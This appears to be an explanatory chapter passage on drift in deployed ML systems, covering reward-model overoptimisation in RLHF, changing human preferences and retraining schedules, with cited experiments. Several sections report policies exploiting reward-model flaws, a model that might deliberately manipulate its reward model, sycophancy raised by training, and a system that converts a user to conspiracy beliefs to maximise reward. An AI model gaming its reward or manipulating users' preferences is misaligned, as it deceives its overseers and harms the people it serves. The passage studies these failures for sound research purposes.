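Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is running, without labels. After each frame, Fang and colleagues update roughly one parameter in 10,000 to make the perception outputs more confident and to bring an earlier planned position closer to where the car went. They keep an update only if it brings the planned position closer. Under heavy artificial noise, this recovered on average 36 per cent of the lost planning accuracy and removed 30 per cent of the rise in collision rate across six driving models. They caution that confidence doesn't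 guarantee correctness. When they removed the rule for rejecting updates, one model's collision rate was slightly worse than with no adaptation. Adaptation also complicates monitoring. When a frozen model's outputs change, the inputs must have changed, but an adapting model's outputs can also change because of its own updates. An alarm based on falling confidence may fail to sound because adaptation raises confidence even when the model is wrong. The validation score from before release no longer describes the model that is driving. Engineers could compare the adapted model with a frozen copy run on the same images, and regularly test saved versions of the adapted model on the fixed validation set. Fang and colleagues didn't test such a monitor, and they reset the model after every recorded scene of about 20 seconds, so their results can't show how much it would change during a day of driving.

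## Experiments on reward models when the policy changes

Even if users, prompts and standards stay the same, training a policy against a reward model shifts the policy's answers towards those the reward model overrates. In best-of-n sampling, the simplest example, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every answer without the flaw. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has the flaw about 10 per cent of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 63 per cent. But the flaw can lower the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs of the original answers by at most about 0.2 percentage points, because only about 0.2 per cent of random pairs contain it.

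### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward model

Measuring overoptimisation directly would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement by replacing the human judges with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model whose scores count as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers held out a tenth of them. They used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

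The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly overoptimisation erodes it. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats at n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

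Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Both curves are flat near the top. With best-of-n sampling, exceeding the optimal KL divergence by 44 per cent reduces the gain by only 4 per cent. A developer who checks the policy with a few hundred human comparisons would struggle to find the exact peak, but would lose little by stopping slightly late.

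Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the proxy score $s$ is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both following bell curves with mean zero. The expected gold score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls, and if the two variances are equal, it rises half as much. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall observed in experiments mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and training then produces answers past the point where extra length helps. This is covariate shift, because the distribution of answers changes while the gold model's judgement of any given answer stays the same.

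Developers can calculate KL divergence without labels, which makes it a convenient drift monitor, but no single alarm level suits every system. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a limit set for one would be wrong for the other. Larger proxy reward models and more data also reduced overoptimisation, but policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

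Strengthening the usual KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made the score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. These methods therefore don't avoid overoptimisation, and they leave developers without a proxy score to compare with human judgements.

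### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the expected gain over the original policy can't exceed

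$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are suitable for a given prompt. The second term has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average.

Extra data raises the limit slowly because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If $p$ is 0.001, the limit with 300,000 comparisons is about 3.6 standard deviations, and KL divergence beyond 6.4 nats can't raise it. With ten times as many comparisons, the limit is still only 4.2 standard deviations, and KL divergence stops raising it at 8.7 nats.

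Aouad and colleagues tested this relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, $\ln M$ explained 99.0 per cent, and $M$ explained only 57 per cent. The first two fits are too close to tell apart for that proxy, but the best gold score clearly grew much more slowly than linearly with $M$. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the larger datasets were also more varied.

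Their experiments selected or reweighted answers from the original model and never trained a policy. Their theory also assumes that the researchers choose the pairs without knowing which answers are good. It can't predict the effect of collecting comparisons from a policy that has already improved, which is how developers usually try to limit overoptimisation.

### Retraining the reward model in four rounds

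Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh comparisons. Suppose that a developer trains the policy in $k$ rounds, each covering a distance $d/k$, with a new reward model every time. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k).$$

Retraining for $k$ rounds therefore adds $\beta d\ln k$. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, but the fifth adds only $0.22\,\beta d$. Gao and colleagues did not test the assumptions.

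*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated rounds of reward model and policy training. At the start of each round, the current policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a simulation framework for research on learning from human feedback. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new proxy on these comparisons, always from the same base model, and then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million.

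They ran four rounds with eight random seeds for most settings, and scored the policy's answers to 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps. They varied what carried over between rounds:

- They trained the proxy on the latest comparisons alone, on all comparisons so far, or on an equal sample from every round.
- They scored answers with the latest proxy alone or combined it with earlier ones.
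- They started each round's policy from the original model, from the previous round's policy, or from a point between the two.

The best results came from pooling all the comparisons and resetting the policy to the original model each round. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with every round, but the gains shrank after the third, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

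The first-round policy collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, and its average gold score became negative. By the fourth round, policies that started from the original model kept positive scores even at high KL divergence, no matter how the researchers combined the data. This was true even when the proxy learned only from the latest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round. The improvement in that case can't be due to more data, so it probably came from comparing more recent outputs. That setting had only four seeds, so the evidence for it is somewhat weaker than for the others.

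Pooling improved results further, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and much of the improvement probably came from the larger dataset. By the fourth round, the pooled proxy had 4,000 comparisons, and a sample of 1,000 spread equally over all the rounds was only slightly better than the latest 1,000. With pooling, training the proxy takes more compute every round, although the number of new labels doesn't grow.

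Combining several proxies was less effective. Averaging the scores or parameters of 70-million-parameter proxies did about as well as using the latest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to the results of pooled data.

When each round started from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even with a newer proxy. Starting from an intermediate point improved the average, but the most badly overoptimised runs did not recover. Resetting the policy avoids this problem but discards the previous round's training.

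These failures show that a retrained reward model may be unable to repair a policy if the developer collects the new comparisons too late. They don't refute Gao and colleagues' estimate, because that estimate assumes many short rounds, and the policies in this experiment had already gone far past their peak.

### The high-scoring answers that an average can hide

Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores on held-out instructions. They rescaled both to the same mean and variance, then measured the difference with maximum mean discrepancy, the distance used earlier to compare old and new images. In every round, the difference shrank at first but grew again at high KL divergence, with the fastest growth in the first round. Average scores can hide this disagreement because it may involve only a few very high-scoring answers, which most influence further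 training.

This measure can also miss ranking errors, because it compares how often each score occurs, not which answers receive it. If a proxy reversed the gold model's ranking and the scores were symmetric around their mean, the two distributions would be identical. Developers can't calculate the measure in practice, since real annotators choose between answers instead of giving gold scores.

Theory also doesn't guarantee that repeated retraining will converge. Wolf and colleagues relate this retraining to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they later receive. A reward model is stable if retraining it on the outputs of the policy trained with it gives the same reward model again. A theorem guarantees rapid convergence to a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the data. Reinforcement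 learning generally violates that condition, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy.

### What small models and simulated judges leave out

The first-round proxy may have been unusually weak. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size, and Wolf and colleagues' first proxy had only 1,000. That threshold may not apply here because the models and data differ, but a developer with a much better first reward model might see a later collapse and a smaller benefit from retraining. The 200-nat figure is therefore specific to this set-up and shouldn't be used as a general safety limit.

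Larger policies could also behave differently. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and they thought their formulas might fail for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

A gold model is also easier to imitate than a group of people, because it gives the same answer every time and its standards never change. If the gold and proxy models share a weakness, such as scoring confident mistakes too highly, a policy that exploits it will appear to have improved. Experiments with gold models can therefore show how a proxy diverges from the model that labels its training data, but not how far that model is from what people want.

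The experiments also don't account for the time needed to collect new labels. The largest version of the loop uses only 1,000 comparisons a round, but real annotators would need time to make them, and meanwhile policy training would have to pause or continue against an outdated proxy.

### Repairing the reward model without new human labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the original comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's outputs. For a prompt $q$ with answers $a$ and $b$, the weight is

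$$w = \frac{\pi(a\mid q)\,\pi(b\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid q)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid q)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model that wrote the answers. The probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ doesn't appear, because under covariate shift it is the same whichever model wrote them. The weighting helps a reward model that can't be accurate everywhere to become more accurate where the policy now is.

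They retrained the reward model with these weights after every 100,000 training samples. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred the policy's summaries to reference summaries 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent under standard training. Both figures are averages over three seeds, while most of the other experiments used one. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent.

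Much of the gain seems to come from changing the reference policy for the KL penalty. After each retraining, Ackermann and colleagues measured the penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In a single-seed comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent. Adding the corrected reward model raised it to 68.6 per cent with one retraining and 71.7 per cent with two.

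The researchers also used very mild weights. Full weights vary so much that a few comparisons can dominate, so they raised each weight to the power 0.001, which reduces a ratio of a million between two weights to about 1.014. Their proof that the method approaches the best available reward model applies to full weights. Even full weights can't supply judgements about a style of answer that is missing from the comparisons, just as reweighting clear images can't reveal a detector's error rate in fog.

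A domain-invariant reward model is trained to ignore the differences between original and new data. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) train a language model with two additional outputs. One learns to score answers from labelled comparisons in the original domain. The other estimates the distance between the internal representations of the original and new data, and the language model is trained to reduce that distance. The new data need no labels. They prove that the error on new data is at most the error on the original data plus a term proportional to this distance.

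The method was tested on four kinds of shift. The table gives accuracy on comparisons, except in the last row, which gives a rank correlation with human ratings. The last column shows the result achievable with labels from the new domain.

| Change from training to use | No adaptation | Domain-invariant model | Trained on labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
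| Clean text to noisy internet posts | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten examples to a full safety dataset | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Short arguments to long essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The method did as well as new labels for translation, where the content of the answers hardly changes, but recovered little of the loss on essays. Wu and Choudhury didn't test a policy that moves during training. Applying their method to such a policy could be risky, because if overoptimised answers differ from the original ones mainly in being too long, making the two groups indistinguishable could remove the feature that the reward model should penalise.

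In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first improve the policy using the current reward model. They then pair answers from before and after this update, label the newer answer as better, and train the reward model on these pairs and some of the earlier preference data.

Updating both the policy and the reward model, each with 8 billion parameters, raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, from 23.1 to 54.1 per cent. Repeatedly training the policy with a fixed reward model raised it to 47.2 per cent. The updated reward model's accuracy on a reward-model benchmark rose from 84.7 to 87.0 per cent, almost entirely because it did better on reasoning.

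The newer answer may not be better. If the policy has started to exploit a flaw, the new labels teach the reward model to prefer answers that exploit it. Shi and colleagues keep the policy version that most often beats its predecessor and discard pairs in which the older answer scores much higher. But the current reward model makes both judgements, so neither safeguard would catch its existing errors. Shi and colleagues warn that overoptimisation may occur if the rounds continue without limit. Their good results cover only a few rounds, and a developer would still need occasional human comparisons to know when to stop.

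### How well benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers usually choose between reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons. *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, contains prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on this benchmark correlated with lower quality in the policies trained with them. These models have similar scores, so accuracy may still help distinguish good reward models from poor ones.

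*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that uses new prompts written by people, whereas most other benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that developers later run on the trained policy. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases in six groups, five of which pair one good answer with three worse ones in each case. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first version. The four-answer format could account for much of that drop. If its errors were independent, a reward model that ranks the good answer above each worse one 90 per cent of the time would rank it above all three only 73 per cent of the time.

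Malik and colleagues report that scores on the new benchmark correlate strongly with performance in later use. This is better evidence for accuracy than the earlier negative result, but it comes from the benchmark's own developers. The correlation also describes an average over reward models, so the higher-scoring of two close candidates may still produce the worse policy.

Shi and colleagues found that their reward model's benchmark accuracy tracked policy performance in one experiment but not in another. In the first, they used three successive versions of the reward model to train a different policy. As benchmark accuracy rose from 84.7 to 85.8 and 87.0 per cent, the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 42.0 to 45.5 and 46.8 per cent. But when they retrained the reward model only on answers that its earlier version had labelled, its benchmark accuracy didn't fall noticeably, while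 the resulting policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval than when they used their mixed data.

Accuracy can miss such differences because it counts every pair equally, while training pushes the policy toward the answers with the highest scores. Removing the flaw that affects one answer in 1,000 would hardly change the reward model's accuracy but could greatly improve the answer it scores highest out of 1,000. A benchmark, like any fixed validation set, also can't detect the policy's collapse.

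New comparisons between two of the current policy's answers are more informative, but they can also miss overoptimisation. When 63 per cent of answers have the flaw, about 47 per cent of random pairs contain one flawed answer and one sound one, so annotators will soon expose the error. When 99 per cent have it, only 2 per cent of pairs contain one of each. The reward model may then rank the current answers accurately even though nearly all of them are worse than before. Annotators can still detect the decline by comparing the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version.

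## Reward models when users or raters change their standards

Suppose annotators compare the same long and short answers to the same prompts every month, and over a year the share choosing the short answer rises from 50 to 60 per cent. A reward model trained on the January comparisons now scores some pairs wrongly. Because the prompts and answers haven't changed, only new comparisons can reveal this concept drift. However, they don't show why the share rose, and the right response depends on the reason.

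### Four causes of the same trend

If the share of users choosing the shorter answer rises from 50 to 60 per cent, existing users may have changed their minds, or the mix of users may have changed. For example, the average would be 60 per cent if the original users still chose the short answer half the time, newcomers chose it 70 per cent of the time, and newcomers made up half the sample. Where the ratings come from annotators, the developer may have hired different ones or told them to penalise padding. The annotators may also have begun to mark down long answers after reading hundreds of them and noticing how little the extra length adds.

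| Cause | Data that would identify it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Users change their minds | The same people judge the same pairs again months later | Their choices move in one direction |
| Different users arrive | A fixed panel and a fresh sample of users judge the same pairs | The fresh sample moves and the panel doesn't |
| Annotators or instructions change | Old and new annotators judge the same pairs in the same week, under both sets of instructions | Choices differ between groups or instructions on the same date |
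| Annotators revise their criteria while grading | Early pairs return later, in an order that varies between annotators | Choices depend on how many answers a person has seen |

New users count as concept drift only because a reward model's input usually doesn't identify who is judging. If it did, the right answer for each input would stay the same, and the change in the mix of users would be covariate shift. The developer could then reweight the old comparisons to match the current users instead of discarding them.

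### How often people contradict themselves

People give inconsistent answers even when their standards haven't changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If each person has a fixed preference for every pair but departs from it at random with probability $e$, the expected agreement is

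$$(1-e)^2 + e^2,$$

which equals 0.68 when $e$ is 0.2. The sample is small, but it suggests that a developer could see a third of repeated choices reverse without any drift.

Developers can also look for this inconsistency in existing datasets. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searches two datasets for cases where the same annotator scored similar answers to similar prompts at least 15 points apart, and finds that such cases are common. Some of the differences may be justified, since similar answers aren't identical.

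To measure drift, a developer has to compare agreement over a long gap with agreement over a short one. If agreement is 68 per cent over a short gap and 10 per cent of preferences truly reverse in a year, agreement over a year falls only to 64.4 per cent. The developer then needs about 2,700 repeated comparisons at each gap for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. Drift is easier to detect when preferences shift in one direction, such as towards shorter answers, because this moves the average, whereas random reversals largely cancel out.

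### Following the same people

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described how they wanted an AI system to behave and rated answers from 21 language models. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 530 of them in September 2025. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5 to 32 per cent, but 92 per cent agreed that their description from 2023 still reflected their preferences. The only theme that had become significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42 to 50 per cent.

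This evidence of stability has limits. Agreeing with one's own earlier statement is easier than writing the same one again, and 47 per cent of participants edited their statements when they had the chance. Someone can also keep asking for concise answers while changing their mind about what counts as concise.

In the same experiment, Kirk and colleagues tested the value of old comparisons more directly by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the pooled preferences from 2023. In 2025, the participants compared first answers from four unnamed models. They chose the fine-tuned model in 28.5 per cent of trials and the version without this training in 22.0 per cent. The two-year-old comparisons were still useful, although much of the advantage disappeared after an adjustment for answer length.

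Preferences may change faster around events in a person's life. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The ratings came from real people, but they covered everyday matters such as food and work style, not AI answers. The benchmark built from this study uses simulated users.

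People can also rate an answer differently later because they have learned how its advice turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) found differences between immediate and delayed ratings of the same outputs in a two-week trial with eight people. Those differences may come from new information about the answer rather than a change in standards.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The largest measurement of changing standards comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. On average, 17.1 per cent of the votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair of models this share rose by 1.71 percentage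 points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that met often in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

The log identifies voters, so Chen and colleagues could test several explanations.

| Comparison, always within the same pair of models | Monthly rise in "both are bad", points |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| Each voter compared with their own earlier votes | 1.90 |
| Each voter compared with their own earlier votes on the same pair | 2.30 |
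| First recorded votes only, by date of arrival | 1.25 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Votes between successive changes to the voting page | 1.03 |

Existing voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote, so at least two of the four causes contributed. Voters also seem to have revised their criteria with practice. In the same month, votes from people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad". Practice didn't explain the whole trend, which was still 1.50 points a month for returning voters after Chen and colleagues controlled for the number of earlier votes.

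A "voter" in this log is a network address, so a household or office may count as one voter. The log contains no prompt text. The researchers controlled for language, topic and difficulty, but voters may have asked harder questions in ways these controls missed.

In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner had a trend of 0.00 points a month, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points in seven months. The Bradley-Terry loss used to train reward models depends only on which answer won, so the comparisons stay the same if people raise their standards equally for both answers. But absolute labels, such as the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI used for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, would change in meaning each month.

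Some relative preferences could have changed despite the flat trend. For example, voters could have come to prefer shorter answers without changing how often the stronger model won.

### New instructions and criteria drift

Developers can change the standard themselves. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes a typical contract for human preference data, worth about $500,000, in which the buyer and supplier narrow the goals and methods during the first batches and discard much of that early work. If a dataset records only the date of each comparison, a change of instructions between batches will look like a change in users' preferences. Recording the annotator and the version of the instructions takes almost no extra work. When the developer changes suppliers, it also needs some of the old annotators to stay for a while and judge the same pairs as the new ones.

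Raters' criteria can change as they grade, even when the raters and instructions stay the same. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports a study of nine practitioners who use language models in real products. They used a tool that suggests criteria for judging outputs, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and selects automatic checks that match those marks. Participants needed criteria before they could grade, but grading helped them discover what their criteria were. Even those who started by grading refined their criteria as they saw more outputs, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

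The study documents this drift directly, but it is qualitative and gives no rate for it. Its participants were also developing their own criteria, whereas paid annotators follow someone else's instructions and may revise their standards less.

Some changes in raters' standards make later labels more accurate than earlier ones. For example, a rater who has found several invented references knows to check for them. The early comparisons then need new labels, because giving them less weight would leave the mistakes in the data. Criteria drift may also coincide with overoptimisation, since annotators may start to penalise a flaw only after the policy begins to produce it often.

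### Giving old comparisons less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, allow the scores in the Bradley-Terry model to change over time and estimate the current scores with a discounted loss. If comparison $i$ is $m_i$ months old, and $a_i$ is the preferred answer and $b_i$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$L(r) = -\sum_i \gamma^{m_i}\,\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(q_i,a_i)-r(q_i,b_i))}}.$$

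The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 gives the usual loss. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a comparison counts half as much after $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.9 \approx 6.6$ months. If the same number of comparisons arrives every month, the total weight is

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10,$$

so the effective history is about 10 months of data. The random error is smaller than this suggests. By the effective sample size formula used earlier for reweighted images, it matches that of 19 months of equally weighted comparisons.

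Discounting older comparisons more steeply makes the average follow changes faster but uses less data. Suppose a developer collects 100 comparisons a month on one topic, and the share of people who prefer the short answer is near 50 per cent and has long been rising by 0.2 percentage points a month. The discounted average has a random error, and it also lags behind the current share because it reflects the share at the average age of the data. The combined error in the table is the square root of the sum of the squares of the random error and the lag error.

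| $\gamma$ per month | Half-life, months | Random error, points | Lag, points | Combined error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Here 0.8 is the best of the four values. The best value would be 0.5 if preferences were rising by a full point a month, and 0.95 if they were stable. More comparisons reduce the random error but not the lag, so the discount can be steeper for a popular topic than for a rare one.

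Son and colleagues divide the error in the same way, into a learning part and a tracking part. They also prove an upper limit on how much less reward the trained policy earns than the best policy. For a fixed total amount of preference change, this limit falls with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much in standard results for stable preferences. The proof requires a known upper limit on the total change, which a developer would have to guess.

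Son and colleagues simulated all the drift in their experiments. They used the discount to train policies directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In one experiment, they labelled 10,000 pairs with one reward model up to a certain time step and another after it. In another, they gradually changed survey answers from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. On the survey data, the discounted method predicted more than 60 per cent of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55 per cent for ordinary training.

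The advantage reached about 20 points when the change came late and reversed most of the labels. Ordinary training did about as well when the old and new standards disagreed on 70 per cent of pairs or fewer, and discounting did no harm when there was no drift. Real changes in relative preference are probably much smaller than those tested. If they are as small as the Arena and *PRISM-X* results suggest, discounting may help little. In some of the tests, Son and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

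Discounting has two further drawbacks. First, it reduces the weight of old comparisons even if the right answers haven't changed. If annotators stop comparing answers about drug doses, the existing comparisons have only 8 per cent of their original weight after two years at $\gamma = 0.9$. Second, it doesn't account for the cause of a change, so if last month's annotators worked from mistaken instructions, their comparisons still get the most weight.

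### When the system influences the preferences

Discounting assumes developers should follow the newest preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, question this assumption for systems that can change what people want. In their mathematical model, a person has a cognitive state $\theta$ that determines how they score each of the system's actions, and those actions can change $\theta$.

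In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He scores the first at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. His total score becomes positive at the third theory, so a system that maximises the sum over more than two steps will convert him. Bob approves afterwards, but beforehand he would never have wanted the system to convert him.

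Retraining on new feedback doesn't solve this, because the feedback comes from Bob after his conversion. A new validation set with his labels would also favour the system that converted him. Keeping the original reward model has a different risk. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collected the data, that model will reward the system for keeping him one, even if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

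| Preferences that the system should satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections don't count |
| Those the person had at the start | The system may prevent a legitimate change of mind |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help the person develop better ones |
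| Those of each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those of each moment, looking only one step ahead | Some influence, such as clickbait, works in one step |
| One set that the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All the sets that the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable option |

The last row is their own proposal. It accepts a policy $\pi$ only if the person would prefer it to inaction in every possible cognitive state:

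$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

This allows influence that the person would endorse both before and after being influenced, as might happen with a good tutor. In Bob's case, the only option it allows is to do nothing.

One objection is that influence is often the purpose of a system, as in education or therapy. Carroll and colleagues agree and show that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable, so the mathematics alone can't determine which changes are legitimate. Adding Bob's scores from before and after his conversion also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of him. For a widely used product, it would be hard to establish what people would have wanted without it.

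Their argument shows that training can reward influence, but not how often this happens. In *PRISM-X*, fine-tuning on people's preferences increased sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) by half a point on a ten-point scale, and participants rated more sycophantic answers higher. This supports part of the mechanism, since training amplified a trait people reward, but it doesn't show that training changed their preferences. In *Tailored to you*, a five-day experiment with 992 people, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found that several changes in how people interacted with AI came mainly from repeated exposure, not personalisation. A developer could test for influence by giving some randomly chosen users access later than others and asking both groups to judge the same pairs.

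### Validation against an outdated standard

When people's standards change, an old validation set can make a better reward model look worse. Suppose that a model agrees with 80 per cent of the January labels, and that the standard has since reversed for 15 per cent of pairs. The developer retrains the model, and it now agrees with the new standard 80 per cent of the time. If its errors are unrelated to the reversals, its accuracy on the January labels is

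$$0.85 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.71.$$

The old model scores 80 per cent on the January labels and 71 per cent on the current standard. A rule that forbids any loss of accuracy on the old set would therefore reject the new model, which is better by the current standard, and a larger January set would only make that wrong decision more certain.

The old labels still work for finding software faults and for questions whose right answers shouldn't change, such as arithmetic. For other pairs, developers can keep the answers and ask current annotators to judge them again. One new judgement per pair isn't enough to identify which standards have changed. If each judgement has a 20 per cent chance of differing from the annotator's preference, as in the calculation above, about 37 per cent of the labels will reverse, but only 27 per cent of those reversals will reflect the new standard. If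 the labels on both occasions come from a majority vote of five independent annotators, that proportion rises to about 59 per cent.

Fixed reference pairs can help with absolute ratings. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include a particular model, then subtracted it from the votes on that model's own pairs. Across 18 frequently judged models, this reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could use the same method to check whether a fall in approval comes from a model or from its judges. But subtracting the change also removes any new preference that the reward model should learn. The corrected ratings are therefore useful for comparing models across dates, but choosing between an old and a retrained reward model requires current labels.

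## Scheduled against triggered retraining

New labels help users only after the developer retrains the model, and each retraining costs money and carries some risk. Regol and colleagues therefore treat the timing of retraining as a problem of minimising a total cost. They divide time into periods, such as months, and add the errors of whichever model is in use to a fixed charge for each retraining. Let $p_{i,t}$ be the error rate in period $t$ of a model trained in period $i$, $r(t)$ the most recent training period, and $R$ the number of retrainings. The total cost over $T$ periods is then proportional to

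$$\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{r(t),t}.$$

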